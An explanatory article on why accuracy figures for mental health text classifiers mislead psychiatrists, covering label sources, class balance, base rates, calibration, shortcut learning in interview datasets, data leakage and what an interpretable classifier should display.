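# Interpretability of Mental Health Text Classifiers: Why Psychiatrists Need More Than Accuracy

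## Mental health classifiers and the psychiatrist who reads their output

A mental health classifier is a computer model that assigns a label, such as "depression", or a risk score to something a person has written or said. Researchers have built such models for depression, anxiety, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and suicide risk. In a clinic, a classifier would serve as clinical decision support, software that informs a clinician's decision without making it. The clinician has to judge how much weight to give the output, and a label alone provides little basis for that judgment.

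A patient might send this message before a first appointment: "I haven't slept properly in weeks. I feel guilty about everything. I'm not sad, just empty. My sister was diagnosed with depression last year." A classifier gives it a score of 0.80 for depression. The score appears to mean an 80% probability, but it does not show whether the sleeplessness, the guilt or the sister's diagnosis produced it, and a psychiatrist would treat those very differently.

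### From text to score

Most of the text for this research has come from social media, because people post a great deal and researchers can collect posts without disturbing anyone. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks. Posts about mental health come only from people willing to discuss it online, many users are teenagers or young adults, and the balance of men and women varies by platform. The paper reviews 45 datasets of free text from other sources, published between 2004 and 2025. Of the datasets gathered in clinics, 48% consist of interviews and 39% of health records such as discharge summaries. Datasets gathered outside clinics include therapy chats, phone text messages, student essays and messages from a telemedicine service. English accounts for 62% of the datasets. Depression or a closely related condition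 appears in 33 of the 45, while schizophrenia and first-episode psychosis appear in only five.

Mental health classifiers most often output a yes or a no. *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems* (Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025) covers 89 clinical datasets, some of them speech or brain recordings. Most of the datasets are for two-way classification, such as depression against no depression. Others are for choosing among several conditions or predicting a person's score on a questionnaire. A yes-or-no model usually computes a number between 0 and 1 first, and its developers choose the cut-off above which the number counts as a yes. The datasets are often very small by machine-learning standards. One schizophrenia dataset in the review has data on 34 people, five of whom have schizophrenia, and another has data on 14 people.

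To train a classifier, developers gather texts, label each one with the answer they want the model to give, and turn each text into numbers. In older models, these numbers are counts of words, or of words in the categories of a fixed dictionary. The model multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The weights start out arbitrary, so the first probabilities are poor. The training procedure repeatedly compares the probabilities with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, until further adjustments stop helping. Developers then test the model on labelled texts that they held back. Neural networks learn by the same procedure, but they have millions of weights or more and form their own numerical description of the text. In the newest studies, researchers often give the text to a large language model with written instructions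 and do little or no further training, though they still need labels to check its answers.

The meaning of a score therefore depends on where the labels came from. In Puspo and colleagues' collection, some labels came from a clinician's diagnosis, some from a rating scale or questionnaire, and others from the writer's own statement in a forum. For one set of 944 Thai forum posts, the researchers assigned labels by searching for keywords such as "depression" and "anxiety". A model can reproduce these labels by spotting the keywords and ignoring everything else. A pattern like this, which predicts the label without reflecting the person's condition, is called a shortcut. The invented message contains the word "depression" because it mentions the sister's diagnosis, so a model that had learned this shortcut would score it highly whatever else the patient wrote.

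### How a psychiatrist reaches a diagnosis

A psychiatrist diagnoses mainly by talking to the patient. The US National Institute of Mental Health tells patients to expect questions about when their symptoms began, how long they last, how often they occur and whether they get in the way of ordinary activities. The psychiatrist compares the answers with published criteria. For major depression, the current edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5-TR, requires five or more symptoms during the same two weeks and a change from how the person functioned before, according to the clinical reference BMJ Best Practice.

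The manual lists nine symptoms of major depression and requires at least five for a diagnosis. One of the five must be a depressed mood or a loss of interest or pleasure, and, as NIMH explains, the symptoms must be present most of the day, nearly every day. The other symptoms are changes in sleep, changes in appetite or weight, fatigue, worthlessness or excessive guilt, poor concentration, slowed or agitated movement, and thoughts of death. The psychiatrist must also establish that the symptoms impair the person's life, that no drug or medical illness accounts for them, and that the person has never had a manic episode, which would point to bipolar disorder. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, also requires five symptoms but lists ten, adding hopelessness.

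Severity scales turn interview findings into a number. A clinician scores 17 core items on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. The PHQ-9 is a quick, cheap questionnaire that patients fill in themselves. Puspo and colleagues warn that patients misremember and may adjust their answers to make a better impression, so they would use self-reports only alongside an interview.

Laboratory tests can reveal that a thyroid disorder is causing the symptoms, but none can confirm depression. *How pharmacology can aid in the diagnosis of mental disorders* gives two examples from other branches of medicine where diagnosis is more direct: high blood pressure, which a doctor can measure, and a fracture, which shows on an X-ray. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) outlines a new structure for the manual with a place for biomarkers, which are measurable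 biological signs of a disease. But according to Scientific American's *Psychiatrists plan to overhaul the mental health bible*, the committee acknowledges in its own papers that no DSM diagnosis except Alzheimer's disease has an established biomarker. A former member of the committee made the same point in Nautilus' *I'm Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (2026), adding that the disorders overlap, so patients often meet the criteria for an anxiety disorder and a mood disorder at once.

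How far do psychiatrists agree with one another, then? In the trials that *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* describes, two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions in their usual way, at eleven academic centres. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

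A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Major depression had a kappa of 0.28, according to figures that Mad in America's *How Reliable is the DSM-5?* takes from the trial report. Mad in America is critical of psychiatry, but the profession's own newspaper, Psychiatric News (2012), reported that the trial report rated the reliability of major depression and generalized anxiety "questionable" but acceptable.

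Suppose two clinicians each diagnose depression in 30 of the same 100 patients. They would agree on 58 patients by chance alone, and on about 70 with a kappa of 0.28. The second clinician would confirm only about 15 of the first's 30 diagnoses.

David Kupfer, who chaired the task force behind the new edition, argued in partial defence that depression and anxiety fluctuate over several weeks, so two honest interviews on different days can give different answers. The interview method also matters. *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* cites kappas of 0.75 or more for major depression when clinicians follow the SCID-5, an interview guide based on the DSM criteria, even when patients have two separate interviews. Much of the disagreement in ordinary practice may therefore come from differences in what clinicians ask.

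A classifier trained on routine diagnoses inherits the disagreement among them. When its output conflicts with a psychiatrist's judgement, no laboratory test can settle which is right. The psychiatrist can only compare the reasons for each, which is impossible if the classifier gives none.

### Reasons that a clinician can check

Developers of diagnostic software faced the question of interpretability half a century ago. *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability* (Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2023) describes DIAGNO-II, an early program for psychiatric diagnosis. Its developers compared a decision tree, a fixed sequence of questions leading to a diagnosis, with two statistical methods. No method was clearly more accurate, and the developers preferred the tree because its steps matched what clinicians knew and,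 they assumed, how clinicians rule diagnoses in and out. The team behind MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections, thought physicians would accept it only if it could "explain how and why a particular conclusion has been derived".

A decision tree is interpretable because a person can directly follow its inputs and how it combines them. The same is true of logistic regression, the simple weighted sum described above. Suppose the classifier behind the 0.80 is a logistic regression with the following invented weights.

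| Item | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.4 |
| "slept" | +0.8 |
| "guilty" | +0.7 |
| "sad" | +0.6 |
| "empty" | +0.5 |
| "depression" | +1.2 |
| Sum | 1.4 |

The formula 1 / (1 + e^−sum) turns 1.4 into 0.80. A reader can now find two faults with simple arithmetic. The model counts "sad" toward the sum although the patient denied being sad, and the largest contribution comes from a word about the sister. Removing the sentence about the sister lowers the sum to 0.2 and the probability to 0.55. Removing "sad" as well lowers the probability to 0.40.

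Because word counts are a crude basis for prediction, developers have tried inputs with more clinical meaning. An emotion feature measures how much of an emotion a text expresses, using a word list or a model trained to detect emotions. A symptom-level model first scores recognised symptoms, such as insomnia or guilt, and then predicts the diagnosis from those scores. If the symptom scores are accurate, a psychiatrist can compare them with the interview.

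A large neural network can't be inspected this way. Joyce and colleagues call a model a black box when its computation is too complex to explain directly why it produced a particular output. Developers who use one anyway usually add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the prediction. Often this is a feature attribution, a number for each word or feature showing how much it moved the prediction. For the invented message, a program might delete one word at a time, rerun the network and report that the score drops most without "depression".

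A table of weights is both the model and its explanation, but an explanation of a black box is separate from the model and may not match it. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what drove the prediction, such as "the score is high mainly because the message contains the word 'depression'." It is plausible if it sounds right to a reader, whether or not it is faithful, such as "the score is high because the patient describes insomnia and guilt, which are symptoms of depression." If the network in fact relied on the sister's diagnosis, the plausible explanation is false, and it is more dangerous than the faithful one because a psychiatrist would accept it. Large language models make this problem worse because they can write a rationale, or reason for the prediction, in fluent clinical prose, and that fluency is not evidence that the reason had anything to do with the prediction.

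### What the psychiatrist would ask about the 0.80

The psychiatrist first needs to know which sentences raised the score. If the sentence about the sister accounts for most of it, the score is little evidence of depression in the patient, because a relative's illness is not one of the nine symptoms. The sentence is still useful, since a family history of depression belongs in any assessment.

The psychiatrist would next want to know which symptoms the classifier found, if it looked for symptoms at all. A clinician could identify three in the message: poor sleep, guilt and depressed mood. The third is harder to detect because the writer says "I'm not sad, just empty." A classifier that simply looks for "sad" would mistake this for a report of sadness, and one that handles the negation may lower the score, yet clinicians accept a persistently empty mood as a form of depressed mood. The manual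 requires five symptoms, and "in weeks" gives a duration only for the poor sleep.

The 0.80 may also be unreliable if developers fitted the model to only a few dozen people, or to forum posts that no clinician had reviewed. Whether eight in ten patients with this score have depression also depends on how common depression is among the clinic's patients.

Finally, the psychiatrist has to consider the evidence against depression. Joyce and colleagues describe diagnosis as a search for the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence, which means comparing depression with the alternatives. Sleeplessness and guilt might belong to an anxiety disorder, and a thyroid disorder can mimic depression. An earlier manic episode would change the diagnosis, and probably the treatment. The message mentions none of these, nor does it mention appetite, energy, concentration, loss of interest or thoughts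 of death. A symptom left out of a four-sentence message may still be present, so the psychiatrist would have to ask, and would have to ask about thoughts of death at the first appointment.

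## Finding out what a high accuracy figure means

Accuracy is the share of a classifier's answers that are right. Developers often lead with it when they offer a classifier to a clinic. Even a figure above 90% can seem more reliable than it is, because it depends heavily on the mix of people in the test set and can result from quirks of the data that don't occur in any clinic. Checking the figure takes some arithmetic and some reading about how the researchers collected, labelled and divided their texts.

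### Class balance

An accuracy figure needs to be compared with the accuracy of a trivial rule. If 90% of the people in a test set have a condition, a program that always answers "yes" is 90% accurate.

Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, trained classifiers to find people at clinical high risk of psychosis, a state in which milder symptoms may precede a psychotic illness. They used 943 interview transcripts from 581 people aged 12 to 30. Trained research assistants labelled 83.6% of the transcripts "at risk" and the rest "healthy control". The researchers started from three versions of BERT, a Google language model that developers adapt to a task by training it further on labelled examples. ClinicalBERT had already been trained on clinical notes, and MentalBERT on posts about mental health. As a baseline, they trained each version on the plain transcripts. They then built an improved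 classifier that sorts each interview by symptom before classifying it.

The baseline BERT was 83.91% accurate on a test set where always answering "at risk" would have scored 72.4%, but it also flagged more than half of the controls. The 72.4% is the share of at-risk transcripts in the test set, which a reader can work out from BERT's accuracy, recall (the share of true cases it flags) and precision (the share of its flags that are right). Its recall of 97.62% fits 123 of 126 at-risk transcripts, and its precision of 83.11% fits 123 correct flags out of 148, which leaves 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy fits 146 right answers out of 174, so the test set had 48 controls. The share of at-risk transcripts in the whole collection is almost exactly the same as BERT's accuracy, so using that share for the comparison would make BERT look no better than always answering "at risk".

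The same method gives the counts for the other models:

| Classifier | At-risk transcripts flagged | Controls left unflagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "at risk" (baseline test set) | 126 of 126 | 0 of 48 | 72.4% |
| BERT, baseline | 123 of 126 | 23 of 48 | 83.9% |
| ClinicalBERT, baseline | 121 of 126 | 19 of 48 | 80.5% |
| Always "at risk" (improved test set) | 140 of 140 | 0 of 31 | 81.9% |
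| BERT, improved | 129 of 140 | 27 of 31 | 91.2% |
| ClinicalBERT, improved | 130 of 140 | 25 of 31 | 90.6% |
| MentalBERT, improved | 138 of 140 | 18 of 31 | 91.2% |

The improved BERT and MentalBERT have identical accuracy, but BERT wrongly flags 4 of the 31 controls and misses 11 at-risk transcripts, while MentalBERT wrongly flags 13 controls and misses 2 at-risk transcripts. A clinic with few follow-up appointments would prefer BERT, but one that worried most about missing someone might prefer MentalBERT.

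ClinicalBERT's specificity rose from 0.396 to 0.807, and Fong and colleagues suggest that the improved version is less biased toward the majority class. Part of the rise may come from a difference between the test sets, since the figures imply 48 controls for the baseline and only 31 for the improved version.

Developers who know that accuracy can mislead often report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

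F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score doesn't count controls correctly left unflagged, so it can also be high for a useless classifier. Always answering "at risk" on the baseline test set gives a precision of 0.724, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.84, compared with BERT's F1 of 0.90. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, is a better guide. It is 0.42 for always answering "at risk" and 0.76 for BERT.

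The gap between accuracy and macro-F1 widens when some classes are rare. *A Machine Learning Approach for Detection of Mental Health Conditions and Cyberbullying* (2025) sorted social media posts into ten classes and kept the uneven mix of classes in the test set. Its best model had an accuracy of 0.92 but a macro-F1 of 0.76, because common classes dominate accuracy while macro-F1 counts every class equally. This equal weighting also means that a handful of texts in a rare class can move the whole score. *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) combined three models and beat the best single one by 0.021 in macro-F1, but 71% of that gain came from a schizophrenia class with 75 test posts.

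All these scores are calculated from the same counts of right and wrong answers in each class, so anyone judging a classifier should ask for those counts.

### Base rate

Recall and specificity each concern one group of people, those with the condition or those without it. A psychiatrist with a flagged patient needs to know something else, the probability that this patient has the condition. This is the positive predictive value. It depends on the base rate, which is the share of people in the group under assessment who have the condition:

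positive predictive value = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all patients whom the classifier flags correctly, and the denominator is that share plus the share it flags wrongly.

The improved ClinicalBERT had a recall of 0.929 and a specificity of 0.807. The table below shows the results expected if a service used it on 1,000 people. The first row uses the base rate in Fong and colleagues' collection, and the other two use lower rates that a service might see if it assessed young people more widely.

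| Base rate | At-risk people flagged | Other people flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83.6% | 777 of 836 | 32 of 164 | 96% |
| 10% | 93 of 100 | 174 of 900 | 35% |
| 2% | 19 of 20 | 189 of 980 | 9% |

The classifier is the same in every row, but the number of people without the condition changes, and so does the number of false alarms. Precision is the positive predictive value in the test set, so the F1 score falls as well, from 0.94 in the first row to 0.51 and 0.16. Accuracy falls much less, from about 91% to 82% and 81%. At a base rate of 2%, always answering "not at risk" would be 98% accurate.

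These calculations treat the specificity of 0.807 as exact, although it comes from 25 of 31 control transcripts. With so few controls, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.64 to 0.91. At a base rate of 10%, the positive predictive value could then be between 22% and 53%. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than these ranges suggest, because some people contributed more than one transcript.

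A classifier with a low positive predictive value can still help rule out risk. At a base rate of 10%, ClinicalBERT would leave 733 of the 1,000 people unflagged, and only about 7 of them would be at risk. An unflagged result would lower a person's probability of being at risk from 10% to about 1%. A service could use the classifier to decide who needs no further assessment, if it could accept missing those 7 people and had the staff to interview the 267 who were flagged.

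Suicide is rare even among psychiatric patients, so accuracy figures are most misleading for models that predict it. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. Most of the models used coded health records rather than text, but a low base rate affects text classifiers in the same way. The studies often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pooled values ran from 0.69 to 0.93, which sounds encouraging, but AUC does not reflect how rare suicide is.

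The results for individual patients were much worse. In cohort studies, the models flagged 45% of the people who went on to die by suicide and left 95% of the others unflagged. With a base rate of 0.7%, the positive predictive value was 6%. For hospital-treated self-harm, the positive predictive value was 16% or 17%, depending on the type of study. Spittal and colleagues found the models no better than the older risk scales, which many clinical guidelines already advise against using. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

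Two other meta-analyses report similar AUCs. *Can machine learning predict non-suicidal self-injury?* (Wen, Luo and Wang, 2026) pooled 12 studies with 33,366 participants and found an AUC of 0.83 for models that combine several algorithms. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* found a pooled AUC of 0.84 for suicide attempts. For self-injury without suicidal intent, the pooled recall was 0.51 and the specificity 0.96. With those figures, 59% of a model's flags would be right if one adolescent in ten injured themselves, but 21% if one in fifty did.

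Some studies report far higher predictive values, often because of their design. In a case-control study, researchers choose how many people with and without the outcome to include, often equal numbers, so they set the base rate. One model in Spittal and colleagues' review used hospital records from Spain that included psychiatrists' free-text notes. Of the 778 patients, 18% had self-harmed. The model had a recall of 90.7%, a specificity of 97.0% and a positive predictive value of 87%. In a population where 2.1% of people self-harm in a year, the rate the review takes from its cohort studies, the same recall and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 39%.

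Supporters of risk models can reply that even weak predictions concentrate the risk. Spittal and colleagues cite a study of mental health outpatients in which the 5% with the highest scores accounted for 43% of the suicide attempts and 48% of the suicides over the next 90 days. A clinic that could offer intensive care to only one patient in twenty would do much better using those scores than choosing at random, but more than half of the attempts and deaths occurred among the other 95%. *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification* describes a model that put 10% of a group of young patients with depression into a high-risk group. Of these, 20% attempted suicide, compared with 3.6% of the rest, but about six in ten attempts came from patients outside the high-risk group.

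Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate to screen for suicide risk or to decide who gets treatment. They recommend that everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm get an assessment of their needs, treatment for the risk factors that can change, and aftercare of proven benefit.

### Calibration

A classifier that outputs a probability should also be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of patients who score 0.80 have the condition. A model can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it gave every depressed patient 0.60 and everyone else 0.55, its AUC would be 1, but the actual rates of depression in the two groups would be 100% and 0%.

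The meaning of a score also depends on the base rate. Suppose developers trained the invented classifier from the patient's message on a collection in which half the people had depression, and 80% of those it scored at 0.80 had depression, which is odds of 4 to 1. In a clinic where 10% of patients have depression, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the 4 to 1 becomes 4 to 9 and the probability falls to 0.31. The correction is simple, but it assumes that clinic patients with depression write like the people with depression in the collection, and likewise for those without it.

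When that assumption fails, developers can recalibrate on new data. A common method is temperature scaling, which divides the model's sum by a number T before converting it to a probability. With T = 2, the invented message's sum falls from 1.4 to 0.7 and its probability from 0.80 to 0.67. A T above 1 corrects over-confidence by moving probabilities toward 0.5, and a T below 1 corrects under-confidence by moving them away from 0.5. Boulila and colleagues found that their combined model needed a T below 1 on posts like those it had trained on, and a T above 1 on a different collection from the same website, Reddit. A correction that developers fit on one set of texts can therefore move probabilities in the wrong direction on another.

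After recalibration, the model's stated probabilities differed from the observed rates by an average of only about a third of a percentage point in the main test. However, the labels came from the forum in which each post appeared, so a score of 0.80 for depression means roughly an 80% chance that the post came from the collection's depression category, not an 80% chance that the writer has depression.

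### What the labels recorded

Recall, specificity and calibration are all measured against labels that are assumed to be correct. Researchers who need thousands of labels often cannot get a clinician's diagnosis for each person, so they use a substitute. They may count everyone who posts in a depression forum as depressed, although partners, parents and people who wonder whether they are depressed post there too. Other researchers search for statements such as "I have been diagnosed with schizophrenia", which depend on the writer being honest and the original diagnosis being correct. *Then and Now* (2022) points out that studies apply a single disclosed diagnosis to posts from a period of any length, even though depression can lift or return during that time.

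Other researchers pay crowd workers to read and label each post. The workers see only the post, so they can judge whether it sounds depressed but cannot know whether its writer has depression. Agreement among annotators shows that the task was clear, and researchers can raise it by removing the hard cases. *AI as the Interpreter for Identifying Root Causes and Emotional Themes* (R, Ahmed and O'Connor) used 800 Reddit posts that annotators had sorted by the main cause of the writer's distress, such as early life or trauma. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.87, but the researchers had excluded posts with several competing causes. Three people independently labelled 50 held-out posts, and their pairwise kappas were 0.68 to 0.78.

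*Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) tested how much these substitutes matter. The researchers trained three classifiers for schizophrenia on Twitter posts, each with a different kind of label. The first, the "affiliation" model, treated everyone who followed a schizophrenia support organisation as having schizophrenia. The second used people's own statements of a diagnosis. For the third, two psychiatrists read the posts around each statement and kept only the people whose statements seemed genuine. A fourth model learned from posts by patients whom clinicians had diagnosed by interview. The researchers tested all four on 20 other diagnosed patients and 9 healthy controls.

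| Source of the labels | Accuracy on its own kind of data | Accuracy on diagnosed patients | Patients flagged | Controls wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of a support account | 0.89 | 0.21 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 9 |
| Statements of a diagnosis | 0.72 | 0.48 | 12 of 20 | 7 of 9 |
| Statements checked by psychiatrists | 0.80 | 0.55 | 15 of 20 | 8 of 9 |
| Diagnosed patients | 0.72 | 0.76 | 14 of 20 | 1 of 9 |

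The model with the best score on its own data did worst on patients. Always answering "schizophrenia" would have scored 0.69 on this test set, so all three substitutes did worse than that. The errors help explain the result. The affiliation model gave large weights to "mental health", "illness" and "stigma", because people who follow a support organisation write about mental health. It flagged a healthy person who had joked that using a phone in day mode made them "mentally ill". It also treated swearing as a sign of health, so it missed a patient who swore a lot.

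The labels may not account for the whole drop. The three substitute models were trained on Twitter posts, while 99% of the posts from the patients and their controls came from Facebook. The researchers found the wording on the two platforms very similar by one statistical measure, but the difference in platform could still have lowered the substitutes' performance without affecting the fourth model. The test set was also very small, with 29 people. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) found that depression classifiers performed substantially worse when moved from one platform to another. They also found several confounding factors that could lead researchers to overestimate a classifier's performance.

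### Shortcuts in clinical interviews

A classifier trained on better labels can still learn shortcuts. The DAIC-WOZ collection contains 189 interviews with members of the American public and military veterans, each with a score on a depression questionnaire. A person in another room controlled the interviewer, an animated character called Ellie, by choosing from 191 fixed prompts. Many research groups have trained depression classifiers on these interviews, and some have reported better results when they included Ellie's side of the conversation as context.

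Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected that models were relying too heavily on the words of Ellie, the interviewer. They trained two kinds of model, with one version of each using only the participants' words and another using only Ellie's. The first, a version of BERT for long documents, had an average F1 of 0.72 from the participants' words and 0.84 from Ellie's. The second was a graph network, which links words to the interviews that contain them and gives each word its own probability of depression. It scored 0.85 from the participants' words and 0.88 from Ellie's. When the researchers deliberately exploited the bias by calling a person depressed only if both versions of the graph network agreed, they reached 0.90, the highest score to that date for a model using only the text.

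A model can detect depression without reading anything the participant said because the person controlling Ellie chose each prompt according to the last answer. If a participant reported a past diagnosis of depression, Ellie went on to ask how long ago it was, whether they still went to therapy and why they had stopped. Participants without depression could get some of these questions too, but depressed participants got them much more regularly. The graph network based its predictions almost entirely on whether such questions appeared. They came late in the interview, so the BERT model still scored 0.84 when the researchers gave it only the second half of Ellie's prompts, but fell to 0.60 with only the first half.

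A past diagnosis is real evidence, and any psychiatrist would ask about it. But Ellie's controller had already asked about it and chosen follow-up questions based on the answer. A classifier that learns from those questions relies on what the interviewer found out, and it would fail in a clinic where interviewers ask everyone the same questions.

Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, looked for the same problem in E-DAIC, which extends DAIC-WOZ with a fully automatic interviewer, and in ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews with 64 people whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression and 52 controls. Although the Italian interviewers had instructions to say as little as possible, the long-document model had an F1 of 0.98 using only their words and 0.79 using only the participants'. Even a few short questions about family, work and the past week seem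 to have differed enough between the groups for the model to tell them apart.

The shortcut was less dependable on new interviews. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, which the researchers had not used to choose their models, the long-document model scored lower with Ellie's words (0.53) than with the participants' (0.68), while the graph network still scored slightly higher with Ellie's (0.62 against 0.59). The participant-only graph network had scored 0.85 on the 35 interviews the researchers used to pick the best settings, but it scored 0.59 on the 47 test interviews. Picking the best of several versions on so few interviews favours whichever version happens to suit them. The gap between 0.85 and 0.88 in the 2024 study amounts to about one interview.

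To test a new classifier for this kind of shortcut, developers can remove the patient's words, which ought to carry the information, and retrain it. If the classifier's accuracy stays just as high, that accuracy didn't depend on the patient's words. Methods that show which words influenced a single prediction can also reveal a shortcut.

### Leakage and unseen texts

Test results are meaningful only if the test texts are new to the model. Leakage, in which information about those texts gets into the training data, can be hard to detect. Boulila and colleagues examined a collection of 262,276 Reddit posts about anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal thoughts. It contained 149,195 original posts and 113,081 altered copies, which developers add to give a model more examples. After the usual random split into training and test sets, 29.1% of the test posts were near-duplicates of training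 posts. Tracing each copy to its original showed that 50.2% of the test posts had another version of the same post in the training set. With the near-duplicates removed, 30.0% of the remaining test posts still had one.

Boulila and colleagues cite Hammad and Rababah, who found that an earlier procedure had split posts into segments and copied examples before dividing the data. When Hammad and Rababah divided the original posts first, macro-F1 fell from about 0.96 to 0.67.

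Leakage through a shared author may matter much less. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) reports an F1 of 89.34% when each author's posts were kept entirely in either the training or the test data, and a score only about 0.7 points higher when authors could appear in both. Keeping people separate is still the right practice for a clinical tool, and Fong and colleagues did so with their interviews. For posts, the first question is whether the developers divided the data before or after making copies.

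Even when training and test texts are kept separate, they usually come from the same source and are chosen in the same way. R and colleagues trained two models to assign their 800 Reddit posts to one of four causes of distress. The first, built automatically by Google's AutoML service, had an F1 of 0.86 on its internal test set but matched the human consensus on only 34 of 50 unseen posts (68%). Its accuracy on posts that annotators attributed to personality fell from 88% to 8 of 15. The second, Google's language model PaLM 2, did not lose accuracy, with 79% in its internal check and 40 of 50 (80%) on the unseen posts. With only 50 posts, the difference between the two models was not statistically significant (P = 0.24). The researchers suggest that AutoML relied more on individual words and PaLM 2 on the wider story, though a larger test would have to confirm this.

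More complex models do not always perform better on new data. *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification* compared seven algorithms, and the deep learning and random forest models lost accuracy on outside data. A combination of two simpler methods remained stable, with an AUC of 0.84. The researchers suggest that simpler models may suit moderately sized clinical datasets, which have few cases per variable.

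### What a sound figure still leaves out

Even if a depression classifier passes all these checks and its label is correct, the psychiatrist still has most of the assessment to do. The DSM's five-of-nine rule allows 227 combinations of symptoms, and two patients correctly labelled as depressed may have only one symptom in common. One might sleep too little, eat too little and feel agitated, while the other feels slowed down, exhausted and worthless.

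The label often doesn't record severity either, because researchers often turn a questionnaire score into a yes-or-no label. On the eight-question depression questionnaire used with the DAIC-WOZ interviews, the usual cut-off is 10 out of 24, so people who score 10 and people who score 24 are both labeled "depressed". Training on those labels doesn't teach a model to tell them apart.

Treatment depends on facts that a label omits and that the data may never have contained. *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide* describes models for people with schizophrenia-spectrum or bipolar disorder, built from national registers and tested in a second country, Finland. The calibration was robust. But the registers don't record suicidal thoughts, hopelessness, unstable mood or a sudden crisis, and the paper presents the models as aids for a clinician who has other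 information. Two patients with the same diagnosis, age and prescriptions would get the same score even if only one of them felt hopeless.

A clinic can address most of the problems with accuracy figures by testing the classifier on its own patients, without needing an explanation of how it works. That test uses the local mix of patients, so it gives the positive predictive value directly and shows whether the scores need recalibrating. It also exposes forum labels that don't match diagnoses, and any shortcut that stops working at the clinic shows up as lost accuracy. A clinic could also train its own model. In Ernala and colleagues' study, the model trained on diagnosed patients was the only one that kept its accuracy on new patients, and nobody needed to understand how it worked to establish that. A psychiatrist choosing between a locally tested black box and an interpretable model that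 nobody has tested on patients has good reason to prefer the black box.

Local testing takes many patients, though. To estimate a recall of about 0.93 to within five percentage points, a clinic needs about 100 patients who have the condition. That means assessing about 1,000 patients if the base rate is 10%, and about 5,000 if it is 2%. Each needs a careful diagnosis for comparison, preferably from a structured interview, because routine diagnoses of depression agree so poorly. Local testing also can't reveal a shortcut that works at the clinic too. If the clinic's interviewers ask extra questions when they suspect depression, a classifier that relies on those questions will pass the test, then fail when the clinic adopts a new interview guide.

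Even a thorough local test describes patients as a group. If 35% of the patients flagged in the test have the condition, the psychiatrist still has to work out whether a particular flagged patient is one of them.

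## Deciding what the classifier must show a psychiatrist

To judge whether a flagged patient has the condition, a psychiatrist needs information about that patient. A developer can call a classifier "interpretable" without promising this information, because the word has no agreed meaning. Of 15 studies that applied "explainable" AI to mental health, Joyce and colleagues found only four that fully defined the term. Several only named the technique that produced the explanations. A clinic that wants specific information about each patient has to write down what the classifier must show.

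The message that scored 0.80 suggests five requirements. The classifier should display the passages that raised or lowered the score, so that the psychiatrist can see that one of them is about the patient's sister. It should describe the evidence in clinically meaningful features, such as "poor sleep for several weeks", rather than a count of the word "slept". It should show evidence against depression next to the evidence for it, and list the symptoms that the message doesn't mention. The score should come with a measure of its uncertainty. Finally, the developers should name the cases in which the classifier should not be used, which may well include four-sentence messages, and the classifier should give no score in those cases.

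### Transparent features and an interpretable structure

Joyce and colleagues ask whether a person can understand a model, rather than whether it is "explainable." In their framework, an understandable model is both transparent and interpretable, and the two terms apply to different parts of the model. A classifier turns an input x, such as a message, into features f(x), such as word counts, and then computes an output g(f(x)), such as a probability.

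Transparency concerns x and f(x). The inputs and features must match the way clinicians understand the same information, or the relationships among them must have a clinical meaning. Interpretability concerns g, and a model needs to meet at least one of these conditions:

- A person can follow the computation that leads from the features to the output.
- The model's parameters have a clinical meaning.
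- The display lets a user explore how the output changes when the inputs change.

Logistic regression meets all three. It computes a weighted sum and applies one formula. Each weight converts into an odds ratio, the factor by which a feature multiplies the odds of the diagnosis. In the invented classifier, "slept" has a weight of 0.8 and multiplies the odds by e^0.8, or about 2.2, while "depression" multiplies them by about 3.3. The psychiatrist sees a single probability, although Joyce and colleagues suggest that clinicians may reason better with a count of patients, such as "8 out of 10".

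Yet the invented classifier isn't understandable, because its features aren't transparent. They don't distinguish the patient's depression from the sister's. A neural network that reads a patient's PHQ-9 answers has the opposite problem, since its inputs are familiar to any clinician but nobody can follow what it does with them. By separating f from g, a developer can see which of the two needs work.

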